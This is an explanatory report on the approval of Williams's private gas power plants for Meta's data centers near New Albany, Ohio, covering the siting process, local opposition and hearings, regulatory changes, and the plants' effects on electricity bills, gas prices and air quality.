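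### How did Ohio approve the plants?

Plants of 50 megawatts or more need a certificate from the Ohio Power Siting Board, whose members come from six state agencies and both houses of the legislature. The board must decide whether a plant serves the public interest and does as little environmental harm as reasonably possible, given the costs and alternatives. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Basis for decision granting or denying certificate* (2025), the board can refuse a certificate or attach conditions, and the plant must also comply with Ohio's air, waste and water laws.

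Williams used the board's accelerated process for Socrates South (case 25-0185). The process takes 90 days and is open to plants on existing industrial sites, according to a PUCO presentation to state senators. Accelerated cases are subject to automatic approval, as the Ohio Power Siting Board (2025) noted in a case about fuel cells, so the board must act to stop one.

Rob McColley, the president of the Ohio Senate, wrote to the board in March 2025 to support the plant. McColley (2025) expected it to bring roughly $1.5 billion into the local economy and create 1,000 temporary construction jobs and 40 permanent ones. The letter also describes the plant as an energy source for local consumers, which is wrong because all its electricity goes to Meta.

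The board approved Socrates South on June 9, 2025, but left the plant's two 24-inch gas pipelines to separate applications, according to Scioto Post's *State Approves New Natural Gas Power Plant to Serve Data Centers* (2025). Anyone worried about both the plant and its gas supply had to follow more than one case. The air permit process was also separate. Global Energy Monitor lists a second name for the plant, Plato South, and that name appears on the air permit application, so a resident searching for "Socrates" could easily have missed the application.

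Socrates North, case 25-0188, went through the full process, which PUCO lists as taking 195 days. On March 5, 2025, a lawyer for Williams's subsidiary wrote to neighbors about two public meetings scheduled a week apart (Borchers, 2025). At the first, on March 25, people could look at posters and maps and ask questions, but Williams wouldn't name Meta. Its outreach specialist said only, "We have one customer, an industrial company," according to The Reporting Project, a local news site run by Denison University's journalism program.

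The board approved Socrates North on September 18, 2025, and named Meta's subsidiary as the customer. According to the board's announcement, Williams must meet 30 conditions to limit the plant's effects during construction and operation.

Noise was one of the main local concerns Williams addressed in March 2025. The company was carrying out a sound study and planned a 40-foot wall around the equipment. The Reporting Project wrote that the wall would keep the noise at "50 hertz", but hertz measures pitch, not loudness. Williams may have meant 50 decibels, roughly the level of a quiet office.

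There isn't much evidence yet about how loud the finished plants are. The Sierra Club (2026), an environmental group, reports complaints of constant humming and vibration around New Albany, but it attributes them to large technology projects in general. Cooling fans and backup generators at other data centers could cause the same problem.

### Who gets to object?

New Albany can't refuse a gas plant, but it can join a siting case and argue for its own planning and zoning standards, such as those for layout, screening and noise. The city has done this in gas plant cases and says the board adopted its standards as conditions.

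Residents can write to the board or speak at a public hearing if there is one. Save Ohio Parks says Socrates the Younger was approved with "no public notice or public hearing". The claim about notice is probably overstated, because the city says Ohio law requires developers to notify property owners and affected tenants within the project area. But that rule doesn't cover everyone who lives downwind. Williams again used the accelerated process, and the board approved the plant in June 2026 with 36 conditions.

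The board gave local opinion much more weight in a solar case that month. On June 24, it rejected a 180-megawatt solar project in Clark County, Ohio, concluding that unanimous opposition from local governments and overwhelming public opposition outweighed the project's benefits, according to Farm and Dairy's *Ohio Power Siting Board approves fifth natural gas power plant*. The cases differ, since Socrates the Younger is in a business park and New Albany's government didn't try to block it, but the solar decision shows that the board can reject a project over local opposition.

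Other communities have complained about finding out late. Reuters' *LEFT IN THE DARK* identified more than a dozen private power plants for data centers that won approval in under a year with little or no notice to residents. At one plant that will serve only Meta, the draft air permit became public after construction had started, and the paperwork named the customer as Liames LLC, a Meta subsidiary.

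That plant is probably Apollo, which Williams is building near Bowling Green, Ohio. The siting board approved Apollo in February 2026 without public input, according to BG Independent News. At a later hearing on its air permit, residents asked for a monitoring station because the only one in the county was seven miles away. They also wanted Ohio EPA to count pollution from the data center next door.

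### What have people in New Albany said?

Public opposition seems to have grown as the number of plants increased. In March 2025, there were three proposals for gas plants in western Licking County, which includes most of New Albany's data centers. A group called Clean Air and Water for Licking County was already planning to install 24 air monitors, partly because Intel was building a chip factory. The group wanted to record the air quality before the factory opened so that it could detect any later change. Socrates South has been running since the summer of 2026, so that baseline may already include some pollution from the gas plants.

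By October 2026, developers had built or proposed seven private gas plants in the area:

| Plant | Developer | Size | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socrates South | Williams, for Meta | 200 MW | Running |
| Socrates North | Williams, for Meta | 200 MW | Running, according to Williams |
| Socrates the Younger | Williams, for Meta | 250 MW | Siting approved, air permit in draft |
| Neo | Williams, reportedly for Meta | 500 MW | Siting and air permit undecided |
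| PowerConneX I | EdgeConneX | 120 MW | Under construction in June |
| PowerConneX II | EdgeConneX | 216 MW | Under construction in June |
| PowerConneX III | EdgeConneX | 430 MW | Siting and air permit undecided |

More than 50 people filled a hearing on Neo on October 6. In *Public hearing draws some support and plenty of opposition*, the local journalist Alan Miller (2026) reported that about 25 people spoke and at least 20 of them opposed the plant because of its effect on the environment. Supporters talked about jobs and tax revenue. The turnout is good evidence of organized opposition, but it doesn't show what most residents think, since people who object to a project are more likely to attend a hearing about it.

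PowerConneX III had its own hearing on October 22. According to *Public hearing on another gas-fired power plant for a data center* (Miller, 2026), the plant's case file describes effects on wetlands, the watershed and air quality. The plant would also need a new 24-mile gas pipeline.

Residents then took their objections to the city. Attendees counted 65 to 70 people at a city council meeting on November 3, and 11 spoke about the gas plants, according to The Ground Rules' *data centers and gas power in New Albany, Ohio*, a website run by residents. In December, the council announced that it had told staff to hire an environmental consultant and plan a network of air monitors. It also promised a commission to study data centers. The residents complained that the council's letter gave no dates or budget.

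New Albany had already stopped approving new land for data centers, and since April 2025 its rezoning decisions have excluded them as a main use. But the city has a financial reason to welcome the gas plants. Ohio taxes privately owned power equipment at the full local rate, even where the data center next door has a tax break. The city says this equipment brings in more revenue per acre than anything else in its business park's history, and the money goes to schools, townships and other local bodies.

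Ohio EPA scheduled three hearings on draft air permits for December 2026, with Socrates the Younger on December 1, Neo on December 17 and PowerConneX III on December 21. The first clashed with a city council meeting, and Ohio EPA turned down the city's request to move the hearing. The siting board could also decide on Neo on December 17, so it might approve the plant before Ohio EPA has heard everyone's comments. Williams would still need the air permit.

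### How was xAI's case different?

xAI started running gas turbines in Memphis, and later across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, before it had air permits for them. Regulators there had interpreted the rules as allowing portable turbines to run for up to a year without one. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued over the turbines, arguing that they needed permits.

The interpretation matters because regulators normally issue a permit before the pollution starts, so they can set limits, require catalysts and take comments while the developer can still change the design. A portable turbine can produce the same exhaust as a permanent one, and people living nearby could be exposed to it for a year.

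Williams built both Ohio plants as permanent facilities, took them through the siting board and applied for an air permit. People can fairly criticize the speed of Ohio's process and how little notice it gave them, but the Socrates plants are not a case of turbines running without a permit. Tom's Hardware's comparison with xAI's early generators could easily give that impression.

### Which rules changed in 2026?

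The main federal change was the Trump administration's attempt to repeal the limits on carbon dioxide from power plants that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had adopted under President Biden. The agency sent its final repeal to the White House for review on May 14, 2026. It was still there on August 17, five days after the normal 90-day review period ended (Marcellus Drilling News, *Dead Rule Walking*, 2026). Meanwhile, state regulators kept writing the limits into permits for new gas plants (Chemnick, *Gas plant permits still include EPA's carbon rules*, 2026).

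The repeal should make no difference to the first two Socrates plants. The federal carbon limits for new power plants cover turbines that burn more than 250 million BTU an hour and can sell more than 25 megawatts to the grid. A Titan 250, the largest turbine at Socrates, burns about 225 million BTU an hour and has no grid connection. Williams could therefore build 400 megawatts of gas generation from many small, off-grid turbines without coming under the limits.

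An Ohio law that took effect in August 2025 encouraged behind-the-meter power and created shorter reviews, including a 45-day review in areas the state wants to develop and a 60-day review for sites the developer controls. Williams didn't need the law for either Socrates plant because it applied for both before the law took effect. Later projects could benefit. Developers have applied to build eight private gas plants in Ohio since the beginning of 2025, according to Signal Ohio.

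Some politicians have tried to slow the growth of data centers. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national halt to new data centers until there are stronger safeguards. At least nine states have considered their own restrictions, though Maine's governor vetoed one. In Ohio, the town of Ashville temporarily stopped new data centers, and in May Governor Mike DeWine paused new requests for data center tax exemptions. These measures would not shut down a gas plant that is already running.

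### Do private plants protect other customers' bills?

Private plants spare other customers some costs. AEP Ohio doesn't have to build lines for the 400 megawatts that the tents use, and PJM doesn't have to find power stations to supply them. When the state approved Socrates North, DeWine praised it as "helping to protect consumers from increased costs". President Trump has asked technology companies to make a voluntary pledge to supply or pay for their own power.

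When the siting board approved Socrates the Younger, its spokesman said, "Taxpayers and ratepayers will not pay any of the costs" (Beasley, 2026, *Central Ohio Data Center Will Have Its Own Power Plant*). That is true of the construction bill, which Williams pays and recovers from Meta. But Bird and colleagues point out that Ohio's sales tax exemption for data centers can also cover the equipment that generates their electricity. If Williams or Meta uses the exemption, the state gives up some revenue.

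Keeping the tents off the grid has probably helped AEP Ohio's other customers so far. If the tents were connected, Meta would pay minimum charges that would help cover the cost of shared lines, and a large customer can lower everyone else's bills where the grid has plenty of room. But central Ohio's lines are nearly full, so the cost of expanding them probably matters more than the lost payments. If Meta connects the tents in the 2030s, the question of who pays for the lines will come up again.

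The effect on gas prices is harder to avoid. Bird and colleagues argue that private plants compete with households and factories for gas and turbines. But at full load, the two Socrates plants would burn about 88 million cubic feet of gas a day, less than 0.1% of American production and too little to noticeably affect anyone's bill.

Many such plants together could raise gas prices. If private generators serve 22.5 gigawatts of data center demand by 2030, as Enverus forecasts, they would need about 5 billion cubic feet of gas a day, or roughly 5% of US gas production, assuming they use 9,500 BTU per kilowatt-hour. The 74 plants that Bird and colleagues counted would burn about 30 billion cubic feet a day, more than a quarter of production, but developers are unlikely to build them all. Higher gas prices would raise heating bills, and also electricity bills, because gas power stations often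 set the wholesale price of electricity in PJM's region.

Local air pollution is the clearest harm to people outside the deal between Meta and Williams. Grid power would have come from power stations across many states, some of them burning coal, whereas the private plants concentrate much more of the pollution in one business park. Save Ohio Parks says up to 11,500 children live in the project area of Socrates the Younger, though it doesn't define the area. The Ground Rules, written by residents, estimates deaths from the seven plants' fine particles, assuming full output all year. It describes the figure as a statistical one spread across millions of people in several states, so it can't show the risk to any one household in New Albany.
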